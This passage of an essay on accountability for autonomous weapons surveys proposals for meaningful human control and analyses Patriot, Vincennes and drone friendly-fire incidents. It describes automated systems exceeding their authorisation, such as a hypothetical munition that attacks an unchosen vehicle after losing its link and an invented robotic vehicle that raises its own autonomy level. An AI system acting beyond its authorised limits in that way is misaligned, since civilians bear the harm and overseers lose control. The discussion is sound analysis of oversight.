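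The reply to Sparrow is that the commander controlled whether to run the risk, even without controlling how it turned out. The comparison with child soldiers supports this reply better than it supports Sparrow. We can blame an adult who gave a ten-year-old a rifle without blaming the child for the killing, and the ICC convicted Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in combat. But the reply works only if taking the risk was wrong. A commander who had good reason to launch and took every feasible precaution has no wrongful decision to answer for.

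Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, try to cover that case too. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. The families would then know who was responsible, and that person would have to explain the deaths and perhaps resign. But accepting responsibility in advance cannot create criminal intent, so the person would be accountable without being criminally guilty.

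Another reply, that the state answers in any case, is partly right because the transition does not affect whether the strike was the state's conduct. The state can explain the deaths to the relatives and pay them, which meets some of what Sparrow thinks they deserve. But it is legally responsible only if it has breached an obligation, and paying out of public funds puts little pressure on the officer who authorises the next launch.

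Others look for responsibility in the group. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013), argues that the military chain of command already offers a way to assign responsibility for autonomous weapons. Seumas Miller argues more fully that collective responsibility belongs to individuals who act together. In his example, an analyst identifies a man planting a bomb and an operator fires a drone's missile at him. Each acts because the other will do their part, and both want the man killed only if he really is planting a bomb. Each is therefore responsible for the killing, jointly with the other. Armed forces can turn this joint responsibility into institutional duties by designing roles in advance, and Miller thinks this can close responsibility gaps.

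The account fits the operator and the commander, who both wanted the truck destroyed and depended on each other to do it. It fits the engineer less well, since someone who set a threshold at a company years earlier hardly shared a plan with them. Seumas Miller would also object to the munition itself, because he would prohibit weapons that nobody can override, and nobody could override this one after 4:20. In the ordinary case, he requires a supervisor to have enough time and information to judge whether to override the weapon. He suggests that a whole unit could be criminally liable for the worst outcomes, with heavier punishment for commanders than for subordinates. The ICC could not try a unit, because it has jurisdiction only over natural persons.

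Ordinary accidents of war also have no culprit. Matthew Miller describes a satellite-guided bomb that strikes a civilian building after an unexpected guidance error. If the crew and the commander reasonably relied on the bomb, they probably broke no law, but the commander must have the error investigated and prevent another. Miller argues that an autonomous weapon's mistake is unforeseeable only the first time. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen but objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible.

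The disagreement is therefore partly about frequency. If munitions rarely strike the wrong vehicle after losing their link, a case in which nobody is at fault is as tragic as a stray bomb, but no more unusual. If such strikes are common, commanders can foresee them and are at fault for launching the munitions near civilians. The difficult cases lie in between, when each failure has a new cause, such as a change in the enemy's jamming or an update that alters how the software handles dust. Matthew Miller's argument is weakest in these cases, though a commander who has seen several different failures should probably expect more.

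The replies do little about missing evidence or faults spread over several people. A commander who has accepted every risk in advance still can't tell the families whether the software or the traffic report was to blame. Joint responsibility puts the commander and the operator in the same inquiry but doesn't determine how much blame each should bear, which some researchers have tried to measure formally. Filler holds that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He is largely right about these two problems, because an armed force can decide before launch what the munition records and who answers for it from 4:25, although it can't decide in advance that someone is guilty of a crime.

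## Proposals for keeping a human answerable at every level

If an armed force names someone to answer for a munition after its radio link fails, but that person could not have changed the outcome, the force may only have chosen a scapegoat in advance. Most proposals for avoiding this start from *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people keep enough control over the use of force to remain responsible for it. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase in 2013 (Wood, *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, 2026). He wanted the UK government to require such control over "individual attacks". The Geneva negotiators have since adopted other wording, but researchers still use the phrase and disagree about how much control it requires and when.

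### Control over each attack

Moyes developed the idea with the political scientist Heather Roff. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper they wrote for diplomats in 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates they should, without clearly understanding the situation, does not really have control either. "Meaningful" refers to whatever is missing in the second case, and the paper leaves states to negotiate the details.

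It lists what strengthens control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action, and people who face consequences. Some details are relevant to transitions between levels of autonomy. A person must start the weapon while the information behind that decision still holds. A person, or another system or process, must also be able to intervene in time. A munition that detected it had lost its target and broke off its attack might therefore satisfy this second condition without a working radio.

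The paper's firmest rule is that a weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a person orders it to, and that someone must make a legal judgement about each attack. This must happen at the tactical level, so a general's approval of the whole campaign is not enough. The switch at 4:25 probably complies, because the munition continues the attack on the truck that the operator marked. The lock-on at 4:40 breaks the rule if it begins a new attack, since nobody ordered one.

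Whether it does begin a new attack is as unclear here as it was for the families' lawyer. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that nobody has defined in practice where one attack ends. An attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and nobody has settled how far apart these may be. Roff and Moyes want to define an attack narrowly, because the more ground it covers, the less a commander knows about the surroundings of each strike. That is a good reason for states to adopt a narrow definition, but it doesn't show that the law already contains one.

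Wood replies that international law can treat a larger concerted operation as a single attack. He adds that requiring direct human control over every strike would outlaw anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades, and might also prohibit a shell that scatters warheads over several targets. He calls such versions of the requirement a ban in disguise. His objection is strong against a uniform rule for all weapons, but it is a weaker defense of the munition, which was searching for one truck and whose operator had not asked for a substitute target.

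### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test that does not depend on where an attack ends. They built on *guidance control*, a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions for machines, which Wood quotes. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the moral reasons that people have in the circumstances. These reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. Under *tracing*, the system's behaviour must be traceable to at least one person with a proper moral understanding.

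Neither condition refers to modes or levels, so a transition matters only if it changes what the system responds to or who understands what it will do. From 4:25 to 4:40, the munition's behavior still matches the operator's reason for attacking, that this truck carries ammunition. At 4:40 it turns to a vehicle to which that reason does not apply, so tracking fails. Tracking would have failed sooner if children had climbed onto the truck at 4:30, because the software would not have treated them as a reason to stop.

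The tracing test is harder to apply, because the engineer knew the recognition threshold but not the road, and the commander may have known only the road. If the test requires one person to understand both, the strike fails. If two people's partial knowledge can be combined, the strike may pass even though neither of them foresaw it. Matthew Miller's requirement that commanders know the weapon's error rate would remove this doubt.

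Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. Wood responds with the example of a thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable and that the owner can adjust only in the early morning. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, which harms a visiting colleague with a medical condition. The thermostat did not respond to a moral reason, yet Wood thinks the owner controlled it throughout and was at fault for forgetting the colleague. He also points out that the law has never required weapons to respond to reasons.

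The example shows that people can be answerable for a device that cannot respond to reasons, but it is less convincing about control. A defender of tracking could say that the owner had control in the morning, had none by the time the colleague arrived, and is to blame for giving it up carelessly.

### Three roles and a strict default

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) bases the amount of human control needed on three roles the human should fill. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. As an *accountability attractor*, the human keeps enough control for a court to hold someone criminally responsible if the weapon's actions are unlawful. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a person, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, including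 those of enemy soldiers.

The case for the fail-safe role is based on the kind of mistakes machines make. Researchers trying to fool image-recognition systems got them to classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles. A weapon could therefore make fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still make some that any soldier would have avoided.

Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to fill all three roles in every use of a weapon. They adapt a five-level scale, simpler than Sheridan and Verplank's, and make the two strictest levels the default. States could permit looser control only by international agreement, for specified weapons and uses.

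| Level | Division of work | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Always |
| 3 | A program selects and a person must approve | By agreed exception, for example where no civilians are present, as on the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By agreed exception, for purely defensive use against objects |
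| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Not at all, unless limits on time and space are so tight that each targeting decision still leads back to a person |

The exceptions would be if–then rules that set the level according to the mission, the place and the way the weapon works. A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm is harder to predict, so each of these abilities counts in favour of the stricter levels.

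On this scale, the switch at 4:25 may not be a change of level. Amoroso and Tamburrini assign level 1 to homing missiles that lock on to a target a person has already chosen, and the munition behaves like one until 4:40. It then goes straight to level 5, so the change that matters on their scale comes fifteen seconds after the change of mode.

They treat Britain's Brimstone missile as a borderline case. In one mode it searches a "kill box", an area the operator has designated, and attacks what it finds there. They think this mode lacks a link between the human decision and the target. An early version had only this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person mark the target with a laser. The modification is evidence that a military user also saw a problem, though only for one campaign.

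If–then rules are hard to follow when the "if" part stops being true during the flight, a problem that a table of levels does not show. Suppose an agreed exception allows level 3 on an empty desert road and a bus turns on to it. The rule immediately requires the greater human control of level 2, but if the link has failed, nobody can supply it. The only way to comply is to have the weapon break off its attack whenever it loses contact. Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach seems to require this anyway, since even their exceptions preserve a channel between people and the weapon.

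The default also lets a single state block an exception by objecting, which could keep an air-defence system at level 2 while missiles are arriving. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept the restrictive default as a precaution, and hope that the prospect of exceptions will make a treaty more attractive to military powers.

### Decisions made before launch

Other proposals move much of the control to an earlier stage. Roff and Moyes had already described three layers: design and training before a war, control over attacks during it, and accountability afterwards. The philosopher Steven Umbrello argued in 2021 that full autonomy is much less troubling once people consider military planning and engineering design together as forms of control. At the Geneva talks, Australia has described a similar system, with stages that run from legal foundations and testing to the decision to use a weapon.

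This draws attention back to the engineer, but spreading control over many stages also spreads responsibility. Every stage in the Australian list comes before 4:25, and an inquiry would still have to work out which one failed.

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a document that would make this easier. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients specify the treatment they want once they can no longer decide. In an *advance control directive*, a commander would fix beforehand what a system may do while nobody can reach it. The directive would cover the missions it authorises, the conditions it assumes, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and the records the system must keep. It would also separate the functions for which the manufacturer answers from the behaviour that the commander authorised. Devitt leaves the exact contents to each state. For the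 munition, some of the entries might look like this:

| Matter | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Link fails | Pursue the marked truck for up to 20 seconds, on one named stretch of road |
| Truck lost | Break off and crash in a chosen field |
| Manufacturer | Answers for recognition within the tested error rate |
| Commander | Answers for permitting pursuit on this road at this hour |
| Change of shift | The new commander reads and signs the directive, or cancels the permission |
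| Record | Every change of target, with the match score, sent if the link returns |

The permission at 4:25 would then have a named author, and the second entry would forbid what happened at 4:40. But like the Pentagon's rule on breaking off, that entry would have no effect if the software mistook the second vehicle for the truck.

Devitt wants commanders to do more than sign. They would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers and engineers, slowing down fast decisions until a person could follow them. For example, they could spend an afternoon on the munition's last thirty seconds, with the truck disappearing behind a barn in one run and into traffic in the next. Devitt holds that a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not made a free decision and so isn't fully responsible. If test reports had been held back, an inquiry would then have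 reason to look for whoever did so.

Devitt acknowledges ample evidence that advance care directives, which date from the 1970s, often make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because illnesses develop in ways nobody discussed. She replies that a machine can be confined to a few functions and that its goals will not change. That addresses whether the machine will obey a directive, but care directives fell short mostly because people could not foresee what would happen. Foresight is harder in war because an enemy, unlike an illness, looks for gaps in the plan. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

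She also considers road law's approach, under which a company would answer while its software is driving. She rejects it for war because other states need to be able to connect an act of force to specific people in a chain of command.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) share Devitt's title, *Meaningful Human Command*, but go further and want to replace the concept of control. They argue that an enemy can attack any system that relies on constant supervision by attacking its radio link. They propose *mission command* instead, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and leaves the method to subordinates. The subordinate could be a machine, which might in turn delegate parts of the mission to other machines.

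They illustrate this with an invented story in which the level of autonomy changes twice. An unarmed robotic vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander has chosen a partly covered route and told the vehicle to send a notification and a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. When dust makes the vehicle more visible, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle switches to a consultative mode and asks the commander, but the message fails to get through. The vehicle then raises its own level of autonomy and takes the detour. Partway along, the commander receives the message and approves.

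Hepworth and colleagues present this as the disciplined initiative that a commander would expect from a good soldier. It also shows how a transition can blur responsibility. The commander asked only for a notification, but the commentary treats 5 per cent as a limit that the vehicle exceeded, and nobody in the story had decided what the figure meant without a radio. If the soldier had died on the detour, the commander could have said that the vehicle disobeyed, and its manufacturer could have said that it did as it was told.

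Late approval works for a detour because the commander can still order the vehicle to turn back, but nobody can approve or cancel the munition's strike after 4:50. Initiative is also more dangerous in a weapon. If the commander's stated purpose was to destroy one truck, the munition should have stopped when it lost the truck. If the purpose was to cut the enemy's supplies, attacking another vehicle could count as initiative.

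Hepworth and colleagues rely on existing military structures for accountability and place it at the level of the whole unit. They also quote Australian doctrine, which makes the commander both responsible and accountable. The story doesn't test whether this would be fair when a machine exceeds its limits, because the detour turns out well.

### Does control have to last until the strike?

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to keep the power, in nearly every case, to approve or veto an attack while it is under way. They reject the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control at the planning stage. They argue that the state owes civilians a duty of care, and that none of its agents can intervene to fulfil it once a weapon is searching on its own.

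Wood distinguishes the *policy loop*, in which people set a weapon's rules in advance, from the *firing loop*, in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that control requires people only in the policy loop. They can restrict the weapon's range, area and hours of operation, require several sensors to agree before it fires, or raise the confidence level required for firing. In his main example, a soldier sends a weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square, knowing that it cannot reliably tell a tank from a bulldozer, and sends it at night to reduce the risk. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood argues that the soldier was still in control, just as someone who throws a grenade controls the grenade but not each fragment. He adds that users must understand the weapon well enough to foresee what it will do, and that it must not continue learning in the field.

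The two sides differ less about the switch at 4:25 than their principles suggest. Wood would accept it if the commander understood the munition and limited it sensibly. Amoroso and Tamburrini could accept it by treating it as the flight of a homing missile towards a chosen target. The best argument against it is that for fifteen seconds nobody could have called off the attack if civilians had surrounded the truck. Wood can reply that the same is true of an artillery shell, and that longer delays call for more precautions. The length of time in which nobody can call off the attack therefore matters a great deal. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck travels 250 metres in fifteen seconds. Israel's Harpy NG loitering munition can search for enemy radars for nine hours, in which time the same truck could travel 540 kilometres.

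The accounts do disagree about 4:40. On Wood's account, the commander's responsibility depends on what he or she knew. A commander who knew that the munition might choose a substitute, and launched it anyway, had control and answers for how he or she used it. Otherwise, the commander lacked the competence that Wood requires, and arguably answers for launching a weapon without understanding it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would object that this makes responsibility depend on predictions that commanders often can't make. They use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition, under which a commander controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order that would bring it about, and without which it would not occur, in all relevantly similar situations. By this definition, the commander who permitted autonomous pursuit controlled whether the munition would attack something after losing its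 link, but not whether it would hit a civilian vehicle, because the same order would usually lead it to hit the truck. A defence lawyer would describe the outcome as hitting a civilian vehicle, and that defence gets stronger as weapons are given more freedom.

Wood's strongest reply is that a person at the controls can be just as poor a safeguard. He argues that people who work with AI decision aids often defer to the recommendation, so they lack meaningful control even when they approve every strike. If the link had lasted until 4:45, an operator with five seconds to react might have trusted the software and been blamed for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that people trust machines too readily, especially when their only task is to veto. They propose better displays and training, and they could add that even an inattentive operator might have noticed the wrong vehicle, whereas at 4:40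 no operator was able to.

For this munition, both sides could support the same order, to break off the attack once the munition loses track of the truck. They disagree about a commander who deliberately authorises more. Suppose the order had been to attack any truck of that make on that road for the next ten minutes, and the commander knew the error rate and had checked the traffic. Wood could regard the munition as under control and hold the commander answerable for the risk. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably forbid the launch, because ten minutes on an open road is too loose a limit and no person would have decided to attack the people in the second vehicle. Wood would answer that no person decides whom a shell fragment hits either, and that the software decided nothing.

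## What accidents and battlefield use show

Wood and his critics disagree about how well a commander can predict a weapon's behaviour and whether a person at the controls makes it safer. Accidents provide some evidence on both questions. The most useful evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people.

### How Patriot fires

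Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them from the ground. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, a battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. A crew can therefore move the system from level 5 to level 6 of the ten-level scale by flipping a switch.

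Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar was a threat. Patriot works in lower, busier airspace, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. But in the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to approve each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley argued against this reliance in 1992, without effect.

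The accidents seemed to prove Hawley right, so he isn't a neutral witness. But the Defense Science Board (2005) reached much the same conclusion. It found that Patriot's operating protocol in 2003 was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

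Trusting the software was dangerous even if it rarely made mistakes. US batteries fired on eleven targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft. Two errors in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, yet friendly aircraft made up 18 per cent of the targets. A crew could correctly believe that the software rarely misjudged an aircraft and still have good reason to doubt a particular alarm.

### The Tornado

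Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew's equipment sent an identification request and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both men in the Tornado.

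The RAF held an inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises. It found several reasons why the crew had a false picture:

- The software recognised anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected what Iraq actually had.
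- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew didn't know about.
- Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so it lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

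The broad criteria resemble the low recognition threshold in the munition case, and a crew may not know how broadly the engineers set them.

The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that software decided to fire. The ministry's summary does not give the firing mode. It describes the crew as launching the missile, which suggests a human decision, but Hawley writes as though batteries were in automatic mode both before and after the accident. An investigator would need to establish the firing mode before determining who or what decided to fire.

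Accounts also conflict over how much time the crew had. The RAF board put it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army handled the human side of the system, puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the radar first tracked the aircraft and when the software classified it. With a minute, the crew could have called the neighbouring battery. Simply waiting might have prevented the engagement, because the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly and engage early.

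### An order to get ready

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 from central Iraq back to his aircraft carrier. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming missile to the command centre that coordinated them, and two interceptors destroyed White's aircraft. US Central Command, which directed the war, published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. The table compares Hawley's account with that summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* and the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

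| Stage | Hawley | Central Command's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alarm | Launchers on standby, batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles | No mention of either |
| Alarm | Radar interference creates a false missile track | Both batteries and the command centre take the jet for a missile |
| Order | The tactical director at the command centre says, "Bring your launchers to ready" | The centre orders the battery "to launch status" |
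| Launch | The first available launcher fires automatically | "Two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched" |
| Error | The director did not know, or forgot, that "ready" would mean "fire" | Soldiers violated the procedures for obtaining launch status |

The accounts agree that the command centre ordered a change in the launcher's status and that a launch followed. Only Hawley explains why one led to the other. The official sentence leaves out who or what launched the missiles. The Washington Post reported that the centre ordered the launch, but the passage NBC News quotes refers only to launch status. Hawley's version is probably the better one because his team had read documents from the official inquiries, but his word is the only support for the point about automatic mode.

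If he is right, the battery's level of autonomy changed without anyone touching the mode switch. In automatic mode, someone had to act to make the battery fire while its launchers were on standby, but to keep it from firing once a launcher was ready. A log of the mode would have shown "automatic" throughout, so investigators would also need the status of each launcher. The tactical director had the authority to order the launchers ready and did so, but never meant to order an attack. The order sounded like a preparation, but it removed the chance to check again before the battery fired, which standby was supposed to provide.

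The accounts also differ over what the battery was shooting at. Central Command concluded that operators had mistaken the jet for a missile and, as the reports matched, became "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same threat. In Hawley's account, the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker near the expected position and found the F/A-18 instead. If Hawley is right, nobody had chosen the aircraft as a target, even by mistake, until the interceptor selected it in its last seconds, much as the munition's software does at 4:40. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of such incidents.

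### Who answered for the Patriot accidents

Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The US announcement emphasised the aircraft's faulty identification equipment. The RAF board also faulted the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training, communications and the planning of air routes. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told the British parliament that the shootdown had no single cause.

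In the F/A-18 case, Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the attack after launch, not for ordering the launchers made ready. The board thought there was enough evidence by then to stop it. Hawley calls this hindsight. Navy officials told White's father that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch, according to NBC News. The director would have had about that long to realise that missiles were in the air, doubt a track that two batteries had reported, and order an abort. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the Army probably never issued the reprimand. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the soldiers responsible.

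The inquiries were harsher about the institution. In his 2007 report, Hawley quotes classified findings that Army training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement and that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". He traces the operators' mistakes to decisions that developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified targets. Developers did not fully fix the problem, and the operators' training did not cover it.

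Sparrow allows designers the excuse that they could not predict what the system would do. That excuse is weak here because the tests had revealed this kind of error. A court would still need to know who read the test results and who decided not to fix the problem. The published findings don't identify those people.

The authority to fire changed sooner than training did. After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, withdrew their permission to fire even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile may arrive before a crew can get approval, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. An Army briefing in July 2003 recommended operating the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The briefing also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", perhaps meaning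 batteries cut off from headquarters, as the RAF board used the term.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the system's main actions. Hawley agreed, but thought that a poorly trained crew leaves an automated weapon effectively unsupervised, whatever the rules require. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, similar friendly-fire errors occurred. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script, and that the Army had not lengthened training by much.

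### When people kept the decision to fire

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iranian airliner took off and flew towards it. Captain Will Rogers mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter and ordered his crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard. Nobody had switched the ship's Aegis combat system to automatic fire, so Rogers made the decision himself. But he relied on information from the computer that reached him through his crew.

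The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian air corridor. The Navy's investigators concluded that the crew had misread Aegis data and reported a fast, descending aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes a change in track numbers that helps explain the mistake. Aegis had first given the airliner the track number 4474. It then matched the airliner with a contact that another ship, USS *Sides*, was tracking as 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, a crew member answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

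The captain of the *Sides* had correctly judged the contact to be an airliner, but kept this to himself because he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information. Both captains therefore deferred to Aegis, although the captain of the *Sides* wasn't using it. Rogers kept the authority to fire, but didn't know that the track number had come to refer to a different aircraft. An operator in the loop who approves an attack on "4474" may therefore be approving an attack on a different aircraft from the one he or she has in mind. This error would not appear in a record of modes and approvals.

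A more recent case concerns the power to stop an attack. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain took almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement to order a halt. The Navy blamed poor joint training and a lack of forceful challenge among the crew, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. People had ignored or not heard calls to cease fire.

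This bears on the Army board's criticism of the Patriot director. An officer who does nothing for five minutes is much harder to excuse than one who does nothing for ten seconds. But if a ship's watch can stay confused for minutes, a rule that relies on someone cancelling an attack within seconds is very demanding. Experiments on people who supervise automation test this limit more directly.

### Does the nearest operator take the blame?

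Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an accident in an automated system tends to fall on a person who had little control over it. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. She developed the idea from civilian cases. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, for example, newspapers blamed the operators, whose control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level in the reactor core.

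The idea implies that the military inquiries would attribute the accident to operator error and that the operators would be punished for it. Both can be checked against the inquiries.

| Accident | Official explanation | Consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The crew misread data under stress; Iran also shared the blame | The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew |
| Tornado, 2003 | Faulty identification equipment, according to the US; many factors, according to the RAF | None |
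| F/A-18, 2003 | Operators mistook a jet for a missile and violated procedures | A board recommended a reprimand; Central Command reported no disciplinary action |

Iran Air 655 fits the first part of Elish's argument. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the Navy had feared for the reputation of Aegis, but that early leaks blamed the sailors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, listed mistakes including the belief that the airliner was descending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The case does not fit the second part of the argument. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the defense secretary approved the findings but wrote that Central Command should withdraw an administrative censure.

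The Tornado inquiry contradicts Elish on both points. Neither government blamed the crew, and the RAF board listed the software's classification criteria first among the contributory factors. The proposed reprimand over the F/A-18 comes closest to what Elish describes. On Hawley's account, the system turned the director's order to prepare into an attack, and a board then wanted to punish the director for not undoing it within seconds. But the director wasn't the operator nearest the launcher, and was apparently never punished.

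So these inquiries sometimes blamed operators for what happened but decided against punishing them. Armed forces have reasons for this that a power company may lack. They need crews who will fire within seconds when a real missile arrives, and punishing a crew that did as it was trained would condemn the training. Elish's idea also covers blame from the press and the public, which a crew may face even after an inquiry clears it. For the families, though, the more common problem in these cases was that responsibility was spread so widely that no individual had to answer.

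The idea should also be applied carefully, because an operator's blame is misplaced only if the operator had little control. The term "crumple zone" fits the Patriot director, who didn't know that there was a decision to make, better than it fits Rogers, who could have asked a different question or held fire a little longer, at some risk to his ship.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

A version of the munition case is now routine in the war in Ukraine. Pilots on both sides steer small explosive drones by video, and often lose the picture in the last few hundred metres because of jamming or the drone dropping below the radio horizon. Manufacturers therefore sell *terminal guidance*, in which a small computer on the drone follows a target in the camera image and steers the drone into it. In July 2025 the US-German company Auterion announced it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 terminal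 guidance kits.

Usually, the pilot selects an object on the screen and the computer locks on to it. The pilot therefore starts the switch to machine guidance, normally while the link still works. If jamming cuts the link later, the drone is already guiding itself, and the pilot loses only the chance to call off the attack. Such a drone would have satisfied the lost-communications clause that the Pentagon dropped in 2023, as long as it stayed on the object the pilot chose.

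What a drone does when it loses sight of its target depends on the tracking software. If a truck disappears behind a barn, the drone may fly on to where its software predicts the truck will reappear, look for the best match nearby, or stop pursuing it. To a buyer, "locks on to the target" can describe all three. Makers say that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised it from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. These figures don't measure how often a drone hits something other than what its pilot marked, which a commander would need to know before permitting its use near civilians.

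Some drones may select their own targets. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of a Russian attack drone, the V2U, and said that it can use artificial intelligence to search for and select targets by itself. The agency had recovered components, including a powerful commercial processor. Such hardware shows that the drone could run this kind of software, but not that it chose a target in a particular attack. Ukraine, as a country at war with Russia, also has reasons to stress what Russian weapons can do.

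Little is public about who in a unit may permit machine guidance or what the drone records. A ground station can record the drone's video until the link fails, so investigators may be able to see which object the pilot marked. But, as with the munition, the explosion usually destroys any record of the last seconds.

The same lack of evidence has kept an older dispute open. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, against retreating fighters in 2020. It said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not document a specific strike in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or establish that one had killed anyone, but many news outlets took the report to describe the first time an autonomous weapon had hunted people. The manufacturer's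 chief executive said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. He had a commercial interest in saying so, and he was describing what the product can do, not how its users set it up in Libya. Without the mission settings or a recovered log, nobody outside the units involved can tell whether the Kargu-2 was autonomous in that attack.

### What case reports leave out

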